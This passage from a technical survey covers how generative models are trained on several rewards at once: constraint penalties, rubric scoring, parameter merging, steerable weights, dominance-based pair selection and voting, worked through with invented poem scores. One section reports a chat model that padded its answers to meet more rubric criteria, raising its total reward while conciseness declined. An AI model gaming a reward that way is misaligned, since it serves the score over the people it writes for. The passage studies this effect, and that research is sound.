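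The order of the conditions matters more when neither attribute is a simple requirement. If originality counts only when craft is at least 3, the equal-weight scores become 3.5 for A, 1 for B, 3 for C and 1 for D. The free verse now ties with D, a poem it dominates. If craft counts only when originality is at least 3, the sonnet ties with D instead. Such a rule suits cases where the first attribute is a precondition, like obeying the request. For example, Ye and colleagues count a caption's writing quality only if its length is within a set range of the reference's length.

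### A constraint check for creative writing

*RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to creative writing. It uses one reward model to score the quality of the writing and a second model to check whether the output obeys every explicit instruction, such as a word limit or a required opening sentence. If an output breaks even one instruction, the method lowers its score enough to put it below the group's average.

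The size of the penalty δ changes from group to group:

δ ≥ (n × r_max + n × γ − S) / (n − k)

Here n is the number of outputs, k is the number that broke an instruction, r_max is the highest quality score among those k, S is the sum of all the scores, and γ is how far below the new average the k outputs must fall. In the team's example, three outputs have a total score of 19, and one that scored 8 breaks an instruction. With γ = 1, the penalty is (24 + 3 − 19) / 2 = 4. That output's score drops to 4 and the average drops to 5, so its advantage is negative. If every output breaks an instruction, the formula has no solution, and the method discards the group.

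RLMR separates instruction-following from writing quality, so even excellent writing can't make up for a broken instruction. Among outputs that follow the instructions, it combines originality, emotional depth, coherence and style into a single Bradley–Terry score.

Liao and colleagues compared several rewards on the same 32-billion-parameter model. In WritingBench, a language model scores the writing out of ten. IFEval measures how often a model follows checkable instructions.

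| Reward | WritingBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 6.14 | 83.4% |
| Quality only | 7.05 | 80.4% |
| Constraint check only | 5.73 | 82.8% |
| Equal-weight average of both | 7.13 | 84.0% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 86.7% |

Training on quality alone made the model worse at following instructions, partly because its outputs grew to more than 1,400 tokens on average. RLMR did best on both writing quality and instruction following, but not only because of the penalty, since it also filters out groups whose scores are all very high or all very low. Without this filter, RLMR scored 7.34 on WritingBench and 87.1% on IFEval. The penalty therefore seems to explain the gain in instruction following, while most of the gain in writing quality over the equal-weight average came with the filter.

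People also compared outputs for 200 prompts, preferring RLMR to quality-only training in 45.5% of comparisons and to the equal-weight average in 33.5%. Ties were a separate option, so a figure below 50% doesn't mean that RLMR lost, but the 33.5% suggests that readers often saw little difference between RLMR and the equal-weight average.

### Eighteen scores for a story

Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026), in *POLARIS*, used a much more detailed reward to train a 9-billion-parameter model to write stories. A language model judge scores each story on six merits, including character depth and voice, and on ten faults, including predictability and weak dialogue. It can also add a bonus or a penalty for anything the list misses. The total is

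story score = merits − faults + bonus − extra penalty

The merits are worth up to 100 points, the faults up to 151, and the two open-ended items up to 8 each. These ranges act as weights, so faults can lower a story's score more than merits can raise it. The method then subtracts penalties for repetition and for missing the requested length, and gives no positive reward to badly malformed outputs. The final reward collapses writing quality into a single scalar, as do the trained reward models that Rajendhran and colleagues criticize for it, but their method lets a developer look up the separate scores afterwards.

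That helped when models trained towards the merits began to write purple prose, and the team added "overwrought language" to the list of faults. This only partly fixed the problem, as human readers still found the finished model's language heavy and at times "try hard". Rewarding vivid scenes and a distinctive voice also encourages excess unless another item on the list penalizes it.

The model's score on the team's own rubric rose from 18.5 to 52.1, as graded by a different judge from the one used in training. Each training group also included a human-written story as an example of a high score. Without those stories, a model trained with the same reward scored 49.7, so they contributed little to the gain. Two human readers rated 60 outputs one at a time without knowing which model had written each, and the team worked out wins and ties from the overall ratings. Counting ties as half a win,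 the trained model won 67.5% of comparisons with its starting model and 51.2% with a model three times its size.

These results show that a small model can learn to write better stories from a long rubric, but not whether the eighteen scores helped more than one overall score from the same judge would have. The team left tests of the separate components to later work.

### When the total rises and an attribute falls

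A total score can keep improving while one of its parts gets worse. Xia and colleagues documented this in October 2026 by training a 4-billion-parameter model on rubrics for chat. They sorted the criteria into five groups: following instructions, factual reliability, helpful reasoning, communication style and safety. The total score rose throughout training, but the model's results on Arena-Hard, a separate chat test, rose at first and then declined.

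Scores for communication style had stopped improving, and scores on its conciseness criteria, which made up a third of the weight for communication style, fell steadily. The model was padding its answers with extra material to meet more of the other criteria. Because those criteria carried much more weight in total, the padding raised its overall reward. A poetry rubric with ten criteria for craft and one for originality would create the same incentive to sacrifice originality, though the experiments covered only chat, science and medicine.

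Their remedy, which resembles GDPO, normalises each group of criteria separately and then averages the groups equally, so a group with twenty criteria counts no more than a group with two. The table shows average scores on Arena-Hard late in training.

| Reward | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|
| Weighted rubric total | 67.4 |
| Equal average of the groups, without normalising | 64.8 |
| Equal average after normalising each group | 72.5 |
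| One overall preference score, no rubric | 77.1 |
| Rubric total plus the overall score | 78.1 |
| Normalised groups plus what only the overall score captures | 79.6 |

Equal weights alone made matters worse, because the groups whose scores varied most dominated the average. Normalising the scores first helped. Conciseness still declined, but less, and answer length was about 4,500 by the end of training instead of 5,200.

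Used alone, the overall preference score from an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model beat every version of the rubric. Spangher and colleagues' single-score model also predicted votes on stories better than named criteria did. Xia and colleagues got the best result by combining the overall score with the rubric. They removed the part of the score that the rubric could already predict, then added the remainder as one more attribute.

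## Training a model that can be steered across trade-offs

A policy trained on a weighted sum of rewards has one set of weights built into it. If a developer weights craft and originality equally and a reader later wants more originality, someone has to change the weights and retrain the model. Researchers have tried to avoid this by building one model with an adjustable setting, or a family of models, so that a new trade-off needs little or no further training. When the system has to return one work, someone also has to choose the setting, which is a separate problem.

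Steerable training aims to offer many points on the Pareto front. In this research, each point is usually a policy rather than a single output, and its position is the policy's average score on each attribute over many prompts and outputs.

### Separate runs and averaged parameters

The most direct method is to train a separate policy for each weighting of the attributes. Lee, Cho and Park (2026) did this as a baseline in *Which Preferences to Train On?* for the trade-off between harmless and helpful chat answers, which took eleven runs and about 102 hours of GPU time. With weights in steps of a tenth, two attributes require eleven policies, three require 66, and sixteen require more than three million.

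Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, need only one run per attribute. They start every run from the same pre-trained model, train each copy on a different reward, and then average the copies' parameters. With two copies, the parameters of the merged model are

θ = (1 − λ)θ₁ + λθ₂

The user can change λ at any time without further training.

Merging could fail because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Rame and colleagues rely on the empirical finding that copies fine-tuned from the same starting model stay close enough together for the models between them to work too. They hypothesize that the merged model scores at least as well on every reward as the weighted average of the separate models' scores. Choosing at random which copy answers each prompt, with probabilities 1 − λ and λ, would achieve exactly that average, so merging is useful only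 if it does at least as well.

It did better in their test on images, which used a generator with 2.2 billion parameters and two aesthetic scorers. One scorer, ava, was trained on rated photographs, and the other, cafe, on a mix of real-life and manga images. The team generated 10,000 images. For each scorer, they discarded the lower-scoring half and fine-tuned a copy of the generator on the rest, giving more weight to higher-scoring images. Varying λ to shift from one copy to the other traced a better front than training on weighted sums of the two scores.

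The two scores conflicted less than one might expect. Training on ava also raised the cafe score, although the copy trained on cafe scored poorly on ava. A merged model with 10% or 20% of the cafe copy beat the pure ava copy on both scores, so training on ava alone hadn't reached the best ava score available. These results come from the same two scorers that guided the training, so they don't show whether people who like manga would prefer the pictures from models weighted toward cafe.

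Merging models by averaging their parameters works less well on some other tasks. *SURF* (Jiang, Huang and Chen, 2026) measured fronts by hypervolume, the size of the region of scores that a front dominates, counted from a fixed reference point. For a small language model trained to summarise Reddit posts, averaged parameters reached a hypervolume of 0.75, compared with 3.76 for separate runs at evenly spaced weights. In a simple treasure-hunting game, the merged policies were evenly spaced but fell short of the front. Developers would have to check that merging works for each new task.

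### Weights as an input

A single model can also take the weights as an input. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Control of LLMs for Diverse User Preferences*, write them into the prompt as a direction v, scaled so that v₁² + v₂² = 1. The reward for an answer is then

R = v₁ × helpfulness + v₂ × verbosity

Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw a prompt and a direction at random, and have the policy write several answers.
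2. Score every answer on each attribute and keep the one with the highest R for that direction.
3. Fine-tune the policy to write the kept answers when it sees the same prompt and direction.

Weights can be negative, so a user can request a helpful, short answer with a weight of 0.8 on helpfulness and −0.6 on length. This suits attributes that describe a work without judging it, since a user can ask for less metaphor or a darker mood. But the weights can only specify more or less of an attribute, so a user can't directly ask for a moderate amount of metaphor. The weighted sum keeps rewarding an increase (or a decrease) until the loss on another attribute outweighs the gain.

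*Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) puts the user's attribute weights inside the network. It adds a small correction to each layer's parameters, built from a few patterns with adjustable strengths (a singular value decomposition, in which the strengths are the singular values). Training sets most of the strengths, but the method reserves one for each attribute and sets it to the user's weight for that attribute times a learned scale. The scale is needed because the ordinary strengths mostly came out between 0.00001 and 0.01, far smaller than typical weights. Each training batch uses a new random weighting, so one model learns to respond to all of them. Zhong and colleagues tested the method with up to ten attributes.

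### Asking for a level

SteerLM (2023) lets a user ask for a particular level of each attribute. Wang and colleagues train the model to reproduce an answer when given the prompt and the ratings that answer received. A user can then request, for example, helpfulness 10 and verbosity 1. A reader who wants moderately complex poems can ask for a complexity of 2, a level that no direction can express.

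The weakness of this approach is that users can request combinations of scores that may be impossible to achieve. Wang and colleagues, whose own method competes with SteerLM, give the example of a very helpful but extremely short summary of *Romeo and Juliet*. The training data contains nothing like it, so the model's response is unpredictable. A poem that scores 5 for both craft and originality may be equally unattainable.

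*One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two ideas in a method called Multi-Objective Control. The method writes weights such as 0.8 and 0.2 into the prompt and trains on the weighted sum, but it also uses the weights as target scores. It penalizes the policy if the policy's average scores are too far above or below the targets. At each update, it balances the sum against the penalty, looking for a change that improves both.

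The team tested the method on chat, using only reward models to judge the outputs. For humour and helpfulness, its hypervolume was 14.2, compared with 6.8 for separate runs and 6.1 for averaged parameters. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the gap was smaller, with 10.2 for the new method, 9.0 for separate runs and 8.9 for averaged parameters. The new method had eleven weightings and the separate runs only five, and extra points can raise hypervolume but never lower it. The team also writes that its model follows the requested weights significantly better than every baseline, but on the team's measure, rank correlation, the model and the separate runs both scored a perfect 1.00 for both pairs of attributes.

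### The poem that no weighting selects

Most of these methods still train on a weighted sum, which limits the works they can favour. Let w be the weight on craft and 1 − w the weight on originality. The four invented poems then compare like this:

| Poem | Craft | Originality | Weighted sum | Largest shortfall from (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a sonnet | 5 | 2 | 2 + 3w | 3 |
| B, free verse | 2 | 5 | 5 − 3w | 3 |
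| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Poem A has the highest weighted sum when w is above one half, and B has the highest when w is below one half. At one half they tie at 3.5. C always scores 3, and A's score (2 + 3w) or B's (5 − 3w) is always higher, so no weighting selects C even though no other poem dominates it. On a graph of craft against originality, C lies below the straight line from A to B, and a weighted sum can select only points on the outer edge.

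The Chebyshev rule can select C. It takes an ideal point that no available option beats on any attribute, here (5, 5), and picks the option whose largest shortfall from that point is smallest. C falls short by 2 on each attribute, while every other poem falls short by 3 on at least one. A user can still set priorities by multiplying each shortfall by a weight. If w is again the weight on craft, the rule selects A when w is above .6, B when it is below .4, and C in between.

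The Chebyshev rule still gives every poem a single number. The revised sonnet A+, at (5, 2.2), has a largest shortfall of 2.8, so it beats B when the weights are equal. The small-improvement argument therefore applies here as it did to the equal-weight score.

### The average poem and the poem a reader gets

Zhong and colleagues prove that their method recovers the entire Pareto front with either weighted sums or the Chebyshev rule, which seems to contradict the result for poem C. The proof assumes that the model can reach the best possible value for every weighting and can represent any probability distribution over outputs.

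The second assumption resolves the conflict. A policy that can produce any distribution can write A half the time and B the other half. Its average scores are (3.5, 3.5), which dominate C's (3, 3). A policy that always writes C is therefore not on the front of average scores, so weighted sums can miss it and still recover that whole front. Randomising between any two policies reaches every point on the straight line between their average scores, so the front of average scores cannot curve inward to include a work like C.

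But no single poem scores (3.5, 3.5). A reader who asks for one poem gets either (5, 2) or (2, 5).

The Chebyshev rule doesn't help if it is also applied to averages, as in Zhong and colleagues' method. The coin toss's largest average shortfall is 1.5, so it is preferred to C, whose shortfall is 2. To favour C, training has to apply the rule to each poem before averaging. Each of the coin toss's two poems has a largest shortfall of 3, so their average is 3, which is worse than C's 2.

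The second order is right for a reader who receives one poem, because that reader values the poem they get, not the average of the poems they could have got. The order makes no difference if the reader's taste is a weighted sum. With equal weights, either result of the coin toss is worth 3.5 to that reader, which is more than C is worth. A reader who needs at least 3 for both craft and originality, perhaps for a public reading, can't use either result of the coin toss but can always use C. The average scores matter more to an editor filling a magazine who is happy to print both kinds of poem.

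PAMA comes closer to judging each output by its weaker attribute. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) uses this method to train one model without an adjustable setting. PAMA calculates a separate advantage for each reward and replaces any negative advantage with zero. It then combines the advantages using the weights that bring the total as close to zero as possible, which puts all the weight on the smallest one. Training therefore makes a choice more likely only if it is above the baseline on every reward.

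Suppose the baseline is the average of the four poems, which is (3, 3), and treat each poem as one choice. The sonnet's advantages are 2 and −1. The −1 becomes 0, so the sonnet gains nothing. Neither does the free verse, for the same reason. C is exactly at the baseline and D is below it, so they gain nothing either. A new poem at (3.5, 3.2) would gain 0.2, the smaller of its two advantages. Under this method, a poem gains only if it beats the baseline on both attributes, however strong it is on one.

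He and Maghsudi prove, under standard assumptions, that PAMA converges to a point where no small change to the model improves every reward at once. A developer can't tell from this proof which trade-off the model will end up with. In their test closest to creative writing, they trained GPT-2 to write positive, long film reviews. PAMA averaged 2.32 for sentiment and 1.42 for length, compared with 1.62 and 1.23 for a weighted sum. These scores came from a sentiment classifier and a length count, so they don't measure the quality of the reviews.

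With a larger model and rewards for harmlessness and length, PAMA scored higher than the weighted sum on harmlessness (0.44 compared with −0.13) but lower on length (3.14 compared with 5.35). Neither model dominates the other on these figures, although the paper's text describes PAMA as strong on both rewards.

### Where the weights make a difference

Even when weighted sums can reach the whole front, evenly spaced weights don't give evenly spaced trade-offs. Suppose a policy writes only A or B, the starting model is equally likely to write either, and β is again the strength of the penalty for moving away from that model. After training, the odds of A to B are exp((6w − 3)/β) to 1.

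| Weight on craft | Share of sonnets, β = 1 | Share of sonnets, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 35% | 0.2% |
| 0.48 | 47% | 23% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.52 | 53% | 77% |
| 0.60 | 65% | 99.8% |

With the weaker penalty, nearly all the mixtures of sonnets and free verse occur at weights between .45 and .55. A developer who tried eleven weights from 0 to 1 in steps of .1 would get one even mixture and ten policies that each write almost only sonnets or almost only free verse.

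Something similar happened when He and colleagues trained policies at nine weightings in a small game where a fisherman can either fish or gather wood: one of the two goals tended to take over. Jiang and colleagues used the same game and got a fairly even spread from evenly spaced weights. The two set-ups may have differed in how strongly they kept a policy from committing to one activity.

To even out the spacing, Jiang and colleagues' method, SURF, first trains policies at evenly spaced weights and measures the distance between neighbouring policies' scores. It then moves the weights towards the widest gaps, continues training from the existing policies, and measures again. On the Reddit summaries, SURF raised hypervolume from 3.76 to 4.03. The widest gap averaged 2.9 times the narrowest, compared with 5.9 times for evenly spaced weights, but SURF's ratio varied widely between batches (standard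 deviation 5.35). Two reward models, one for quality and one for faithfulness to the post, did all the scoring, so equal distances in score may not look like equal differences to a reader.

Lee and colleagues address a related problem in models that take the weights as an input. The best mix of weightings to train on depends on the objectives. Training mostly on balanced weights worked for harmlessness and helpfulness, but for humour and helpfulness it left the model with a narrow range of trade-offs. Training on weights near the extremes restored the range. Their method, MAESTRO, therefore keeps changing the mix during training, shifting it towards the weightings for which the current model earns the lowest weighted score. Users state the weights they want in the prompt, for example "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful."

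MAESTRO covered the trade-off in 8.95 GPU hours, compared with about 102 for separate runs, and matched or beat their Pareto front. Averaging parameters took 18.5 hours and Panacea took 20.4. The scores again came from reward models, but MAESTRO also stayed ahead when Lee and colleagues rescored the harmlessness and helpfulness answers with reward models not used in training.

A low score doesn't always mean there is room to improve. In the poem example, the best possible weighted sum is 5 at either extreme but only 3.5 at equal weights. A method that prioritises low-scoring weights would keep training on equal weights even after the policy had reached 3.5.

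### Merging story models for different readers

Most of these tests involve chat or summaries. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried steering on fiction and also addressed the problem that readers rarely know their own weights. They trained 16 copies of a 3-billion-parameter model to write short stories, each on a different reward. Their method estimates a reader's weights from the reader's choices between pairs of stories, then uses those weights to average the copies' parameters, much as Rame and colleagues do.

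The chance that the reader picks the first story of a pair is

P = σ((w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₁₆d₁₆) / τ)

Here each w is the reader's weight for a reward, each d is the difference between the two stories on that reward, and τ reflects how inconsistently the reader chooses. Before using the formula, Shen and colleagues put the rewards on a common scale, then scale each pair's differences so that the largest is 1 or −1. They start with a probability distribution over the weights in which all the rewards are equally important on average, and update it after each choice. They use the distribution's average as the weights for merging, so a reader who has made no choices gets an equal mix of all 16 copies.

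Dividing by the largest difference also brings the formula close to the small-improvement pattern seen with incomparable works, which no set of Bradley–Terry scores can fit. For a reader who weights craft and originality equally, with τ = 0.23, the sonnet (A) and the free verse (B) differ by (3, −3), which becomes (1, −1), so the formula predicts an even split. A+, the sonnet with slightly higher originality, differs from A by (0, 0.2), which becomes (0, 1), so the formula predicts that the reader picks A+ about 90% of the time. A+ and B differ by (3, −2.8), which becomes (1, −0.93), and the predicted rate for A+ is only 54%. However, the formula ignores the size of an improvement, so a sonnet with its originality raised from 2 to 5 would also be picked over the original 90% of the time.

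The readers in the main story test were seven characters that a language model, Qwen3.5-27B, played from written descriptions. One had literary tastes, for example, and another was a librarian who favoured clear, accessible stories. Each character compared pairs of stories in both orders, and Shen and colleagues kept only the pairs in which the same story won both times. This removed the pairs on which a character had no stable preference, whose stories are the most likely to be incomparable.

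The same characters then judged new stories for 500 prompts. The table shows how often they preferred the personalised model to each alternative, leaving out undecided comparisons.

| Alternative | After 100 choices | After 500 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mix of all 16 copies | 64.3% | 76.1% |
| Weights a language model guessed from the character's description | 58.9% | 72.4% |
| Equal mix, prompted with principles inferred from the choices | 44.0% | 52.6% |
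| Separate training on each character's choices | 36.1% | 49.0% |
| Single best-fitting set of weights instead of the average | 43.4% | 46.3% |
| Weights that can be negative | 33.2% | 33.7% |

The inferred weights were clearly better than an equal mix, and Shen and colleagues found some gain after only ten choices. But simpler or more flexible methods often did better. Using the single best-fitting set of weights beat averaging over uncertain weights, probably because averaging keeps the model closer to an equal mix. A version with negative weights, which can move the model away from qualities a reader dislikes, won about two thirds of the time, but it also merged the copies differently, which may explain part of its lead. After 100 choices, writing the reader's apparent principles into the prompt also worked better than finding personal weights for the merge.

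Another language model acting as judge also preferred the personalised stories to those from the equal mix. The only human evidence is a small test in which one of the researchers judged outputs as two of the characters, a picture-book reader and a magazine editor, and preferred a different model in each role. Real readers are probably less consistent than a language model following a fixed description, and Chen and colleagues' work with chatbot users shows that real people's weights can be hard to estimate.

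## Learning only from pairs where one work wins on every attribute

A weighted sum ranks nearly every pair of works, including pairs in which neither work is better. One way to avoid this is to train only on pairs in which one work is better on every attribute. Of all the training methods, this comes closest to preserving a partial order, which leaves some pairs unranked, and nobody has to choose weights.

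The four invented poems form six pairs, but only three are kept for training, those in which the sonnet (A), the free verse (B) or poem C beats D on every attribute. These pairs give no information about how A, B and C rank against each other. Adding the revised sonnet (A+) gives two more pairs, A+ over A and A+ over D, but none between A+ and B. A reader who prefers A+ to A but ranks neither sonnet against B would agree with every pair.

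The rule also discards some easy cases, such as the choice between poems at (5, 1.9) and (1, 2).

### The strict rule

Xu and colleagues, who built VisionReward, apply the rule most directly. They score pictures on five dimensions, such as composition and fidelity, and keep a pair only if one picture scores at least as high as the other on all five. They then train the generator with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the winner of each pair more likely relative to the loser. If p is an output's probability under the trained model and p₀ its probability under the starting model, DPO gives the output an implied score of

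s = β × log(p / p₀)

and minimises −log σ(s_winner − s_loser). This is the Bradley–Terry loss again, with the generator itself supplying the scores.

To isolate the effect of the rule, the team trained a video generator on about 5,000 pairs chosen in one of two ways. Ordinary DPO used pairs whose total scores were far enough apart. The stricter version also required one video in each pair to win on all nine dimensions.

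| VisionReward score | Before training | Total score only | Dominance required |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match to the prompt | 1.733 | 1.697 | 1.766 |
| Picture quality | 0.660 | 0.680 | 0.688 |
| Movement | 0.053 | 0.034 | 0.042 |
| Overall | 4.303 | 4.515 | 4.573 |

The dominance rule prevented the decline in how well outputs matched the prompt, and the overall gain was 27% larger. The two sets of pairs were fairly similar, since 72% of the pairs chosen by total score were dominance pairs. VisionReward both chose the pairs and graded the results.

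Movement declined under both methods, even though no winner in the stricter set scored lower on movement than its loser. Training only on dominance pairs therefore doesn't guarantee a model that dominates its starting point. Ties may be part of the reason, because if two videos get the same movement score and the stiller one looks better, the generator can still learn to make stiller videos.

Finer attributes didn't help. Requiring dominance on each of 20 sub-dimensions gave an overall score of 4.539, and requiring it on all 64 yes-or-no questions gave 4.514, about the same as ordinary DPO. Each dimension's score is also still a scalar, computed as a weighted sum of answers.

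### How many pairs remain

Suppose a work has m independent attributes and ties never occur. In a random pair, the first work wins on every attribute with probability (½)^m, and so does the second. The probability that either one dominates is therefore 2 × (½)^m, or 2^(1−m). Sixteen outputs for one prompt form 120 pairs, so on average 120 × 2^(1−m) of them would have a dominant work.

| Attributes | Chance that one work dominates | Usable pairs out of 120 |
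|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/2 | 60 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 30 |
| 5 | 1/16 | 7.5 |
| 10 | 1/512 | 0.2 |

With ten attributes, a developer would need more than four prompts, each with 16 outputs, to find a single usable pair.

Fewer pairs are lost with real scores than with independent ones. Xu and colleagues generated eight pictures for each of 63,165 prompts, which makes about 1.77 million pairs, and kept 760,000 of them, or 43%. With five independent dimensions, the figure would be 6%. The difference arises partly because they counted a tie as good enough and partly because the dimensions are correlated. Correlation keeps more pairs only because each attribute adds less information.

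### Selecting outputs from the front

Several methods apply dominance to single outputs instead of pairs. *Parrot* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2024) trains an image generator on four rewards: aesthetics, human preference, match to the prompt and positive sentiment. In each batch, it updates the generator only on the pictures that no other picture dominates. With the four poems, Parrot would train on A, B and C but not on D.

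Parrot still uses a scalar reward in each update. It generates a separate batch for each reward, with a marker for that reward in the prompt, and weights the non-dominated pictures by that reward. In a batch generated for craft, the sonnet would have a weight of 5 and the free verse a weight of 2, although neither dominates the other. Parrot then sums the updates across rewards. In the paper's own user study, Parrot beat several baselines, but a later comparison was less favourable.

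That comparison comes from *POCA* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which trains a generator to make pictures containing legible text, such as posters. It scores 16 pictures per prompt on text accuracy, match to the prompt and visual appeal. Pictures that no other in the group dominates become examples to imitate, and pictures that dominate no others become examples to avoid. The rest get an advantage of zero.

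| Method | English sentences rendered correctly |
|---|---|
| GRPO with equal weights | 72.5% |
| Non-dominated pictures only, as in Parrot | 72.3% |
| POCA's selection rule | 73.8% |
| A harmonic mean of the three rewards | 74.0% |
| POCA's rule plus an easy-to-hard order of prompts | 76.5% |

The selection rule added 1.3 points, about half as much as the order of the prompts did, and slightly lowered the score for visual appeal. Fan and colleagues compare the harmonic mean, a scalar reward that gives more weight to an output's lowest score, only with their complete method. The harmonic mean did slightly better than the selection rule alone on text accuracy and on matching the prompt, but worse on visual appeal. The results therefore don't show that the selection rule works better than a well-chosen formula for combining the scores.

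POCA would keep all four poems in the update, because A, B and C are non-dominated and D dominates nothing. It would then give each poem one combined advantage, which puts the poems back on a single scale. If A+ joined the group, POCA would drop only the original sonnet, because it dominates D and is dominated by A+.

Selecting single outputs also becomes less useful as the number of attributes grows. Among 16 outputs with independent scores, an average of 3.4 are non-dominated with two attributes, 6.5 with three, 11.9 with five and 15.8 with ten. With ten attributes, Parrot's rule would therefore keep almost every output, while the strict pair rule would leave almost no pairs to learn from.

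### Pairs and targets that bring back a scale

Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, present a method called CaPO that generates 16 pictures for each prompt. It takes the winner from the pictures that no other dominates (the upper front) and the loser from those that dominate no other (the lower front). The winner doesn't always dominate the loser. For example, a fifth poem scoring (1, 2.5) would be on the lower front, and the sonnet at (5, 2) would be on the upper front without dominating that poem. A diagram in the paper shows some pairs of this kind as rejected, but the description of the method includes only the draw from each front.

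CaPO also sets how far apart the two outputs' implied scores should be. For each attribute, it calculates each output's average chance of beating the others under the Bradley–Terry formula, then averages these chances across attributes. Training makes the gap between the two implied scores match the gap between these averages.

The target gaps also determine how far apart two works should score when the selection rule never pairs them, as long as both are paired with the same loser. In a group of A+, B, C and D, the averages are .617 for A+, .599 for B and .264 for D, so the target gap is .353 for A+ over D and .335 for B over D. A+ and B are never paired, but a model that meets both targets must score A+ .018 above B, which is the difference between their averages.

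The team compared CaPO with choosing the pictures with the highest and lowest summed rewards, and with merging models each trained on one reward. The table shows how often each method's pictures beat those from the original Stable Diffusion 3 model, as scored by the same three reward models used in training.

| Judge | Summed rewards | Merged models | CaPO's fronts |
|---|---|---|---|
| General preference | 57.8% | 59.4% | 59.0% |
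| Match to the prompt | 54.3% | 54.9% | 55.7% |
| Aesthetics | 57.0% | 67.6% | 69.3% |

Fronts did better than sums, especially on aesthetics, but they had little advantage over merging. They also give more varied pairs than taking only the best and worst picture for each prompt, which could explain some of the gain over sums.

In *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use the Pareto front as a training target. The best achievable scores differ from prompt to prompt, so they generate 50 pictures for each prompt and find that prompt's front. Training then moves the dominated pictures towards the front, using optimal transport to match pictures to targets so that the total squared distance between their reward scores is as small as possible. A later stage compares each new picture with the current pictures that dominate it.

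Squared distance gives a point of craft the same weight as a point of originality, and it can also average different merits. In the later stage, D would have A, B and C as targets. If the three count equally, the total squared distance is smallest at their average, (3.33, 3.33), so training would push D towards a compromise between the sonnet and the free verse rather than towards either one.

Ba and colleagues measured how often a new picture beat the original model's picture on all four of their rewards. Their method did so 17.1% of the time, compared with 13.4% for the best weighted sum and 13.7% for training on one strong reward alone. Its pictures lost on all four rewards 2.4% of the time. In the other 80% or so of cases, neither picture won on all four, which average scores would not have shown.

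Ten annotators preferred the method's pictures to those from a weighted sum in 79.6% of comparisons, and to those from the single strong reward in 61.3%. The method also used GPT-4o to remove unreliable reward models during training, while the weighted sums kept all four rewards, so the results can't be attributed to dominance alone.

### Letting the attributes vote

Majority voting needs no weights and keeps the pairs on which the reward models disagree. *BalancedDPO* (Tamboli, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) has each reward model vote for one of two pictures, and the picture with more votes becomes the winner for DPO. The votes ignore how far apart the two scores are, so a reward model with a wide range of scores can't outweigh the others.

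Majority voting still ranks pairs in which neither work wins on every attribute. If poem A has better craft and poem B is more original, each gets one vote. Adding voice as a third attribute breaks the tie in favor of the poem with the better voice. With three independent attributes, neither work wins on all three in three quarters of pairs, yet majority voting picks a winner in every one. Similar attributes also give extra weight to what they have in common. Two of the scorers in BalancedDPO, HPS and PickScore, both predict general human preference, so that preference gets two votes.

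Votes can also contradict one another. Suppose three poems score (3, 2, 1), (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, 3) on three attributes. The second beats the first, the third beats the second, and the first beats the third, each by two votes to one. Giving each poem a single overall score can't reproduce this cycle. Dominance can't produce a cycle, because if X dominates Y and Y dominates Z, X dominates Z.

On prompts from the Pick-a-Pic collection, BalancedDPO reached win rates of 85.2% on HPS, 78.4% on matching the prompt and 69.4% on aesthetics, 14 to 21 points higher than DPO trained on a single preference label. The metrics used to evaluate the results were again among those used to vote on the training labels. Tamboli and colleagues also updated the reference model during training, so voting may not account for the whole gain.

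### When the scores are wrong

Identifying dominance requires every attribute comparison to be right. Suppose works are compared on five independent attributes, and each comparison has an independent 80% chance of picking the better work. When one work appears to win on all five, it really does only 33% of the time (.8⁵). In another 41% of these pairs, the apparent loser is better on exactly one attribute. The apparent winner is still better on most attributes 94% of the time, so the filter finds useful training pairs, but passing it doesn't establish that one work dominates the other.

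If each of two attributes is judged with 80% accuracy, then among pairs where one work appears to win on both, that work really does in 64%, neither work does in 32%, and the other work does in 4%. An accuracy of 80% is realistic for images, since the four reward models that Ba and colleagues tested predicted people's choices between 60% and 88% of the time. Shared errors, such as those from a halo effect, make false dominance more common. Requiring a minimum lead on each attribute would remove some of these errors but leave even fewer pairs.

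All six methods were developed for images or video, and none of their experiments includes fiction or poetry. Stories would probably be harder. If the six criteria that Chhun and colleagues used for stories were independent, one story would win on all six in only one pair in 32. The criteria are correlated, so more pairs would qualify, but the ratings are also noisy, and in many of those pairs the apparent winner might not actually be better on every criterion.

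### A probability for every poem

Even with perfect scores and strict selection, the trained generator assigns a probability to every poem. The three pairs from the original example make D less likely relative to A, B and C, but they don't determine how likely the sonnet is relative to the free verse. That depends on the starting model and on how training on other pairs generalizes. If most of the losing poems are free verse, training can make all free verse less likely, including poems that no sonnet dominates.

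These probabilities don't measure merit, since a long poem is usually less likely than a short one and a common phrase is more likely than a rare one. DPO's implied score corrects for each poem's probability under the starting model, but it still puts A and B on one scale even though the training pairs never compared them. Ranking the finished poems by either number would produce a complete order that the training pairs don't support.

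## Choosing one work to return when none is best

A generator that can write every poem on the front, including the sonnet and the free verse, still has to choose one to send to the person who asked for a poem about the sea. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that only a weighting, an arbitrary pick or a person's judgment can decide which policy on a front to use. On this view, keeping several objectives postpones the comparison between craft and originality but doesn't remove it. Choosing a single poem raises the same problem, which a developer can handle in at least six ways.

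| What the system does | Who compares the poems | What the user can see |
|---|---|---|
| Applies default weights | The developer, before any request | Nothing, unless the developer publishes the weights |
| Infers weights from the prompt | A trained network | Usually nothing |
| Applies weights the user sets | The user, without seeing the poems | The weights, but not the poems that lost |
| Picks at random from the front | Nobody | Nothing, unless the system discloses it |
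| Shows several works | The user, after reading them | The works shown, but not the ones left out |
| Asks a question first | The user, from a description | The question and its options |

### Weights set in advance

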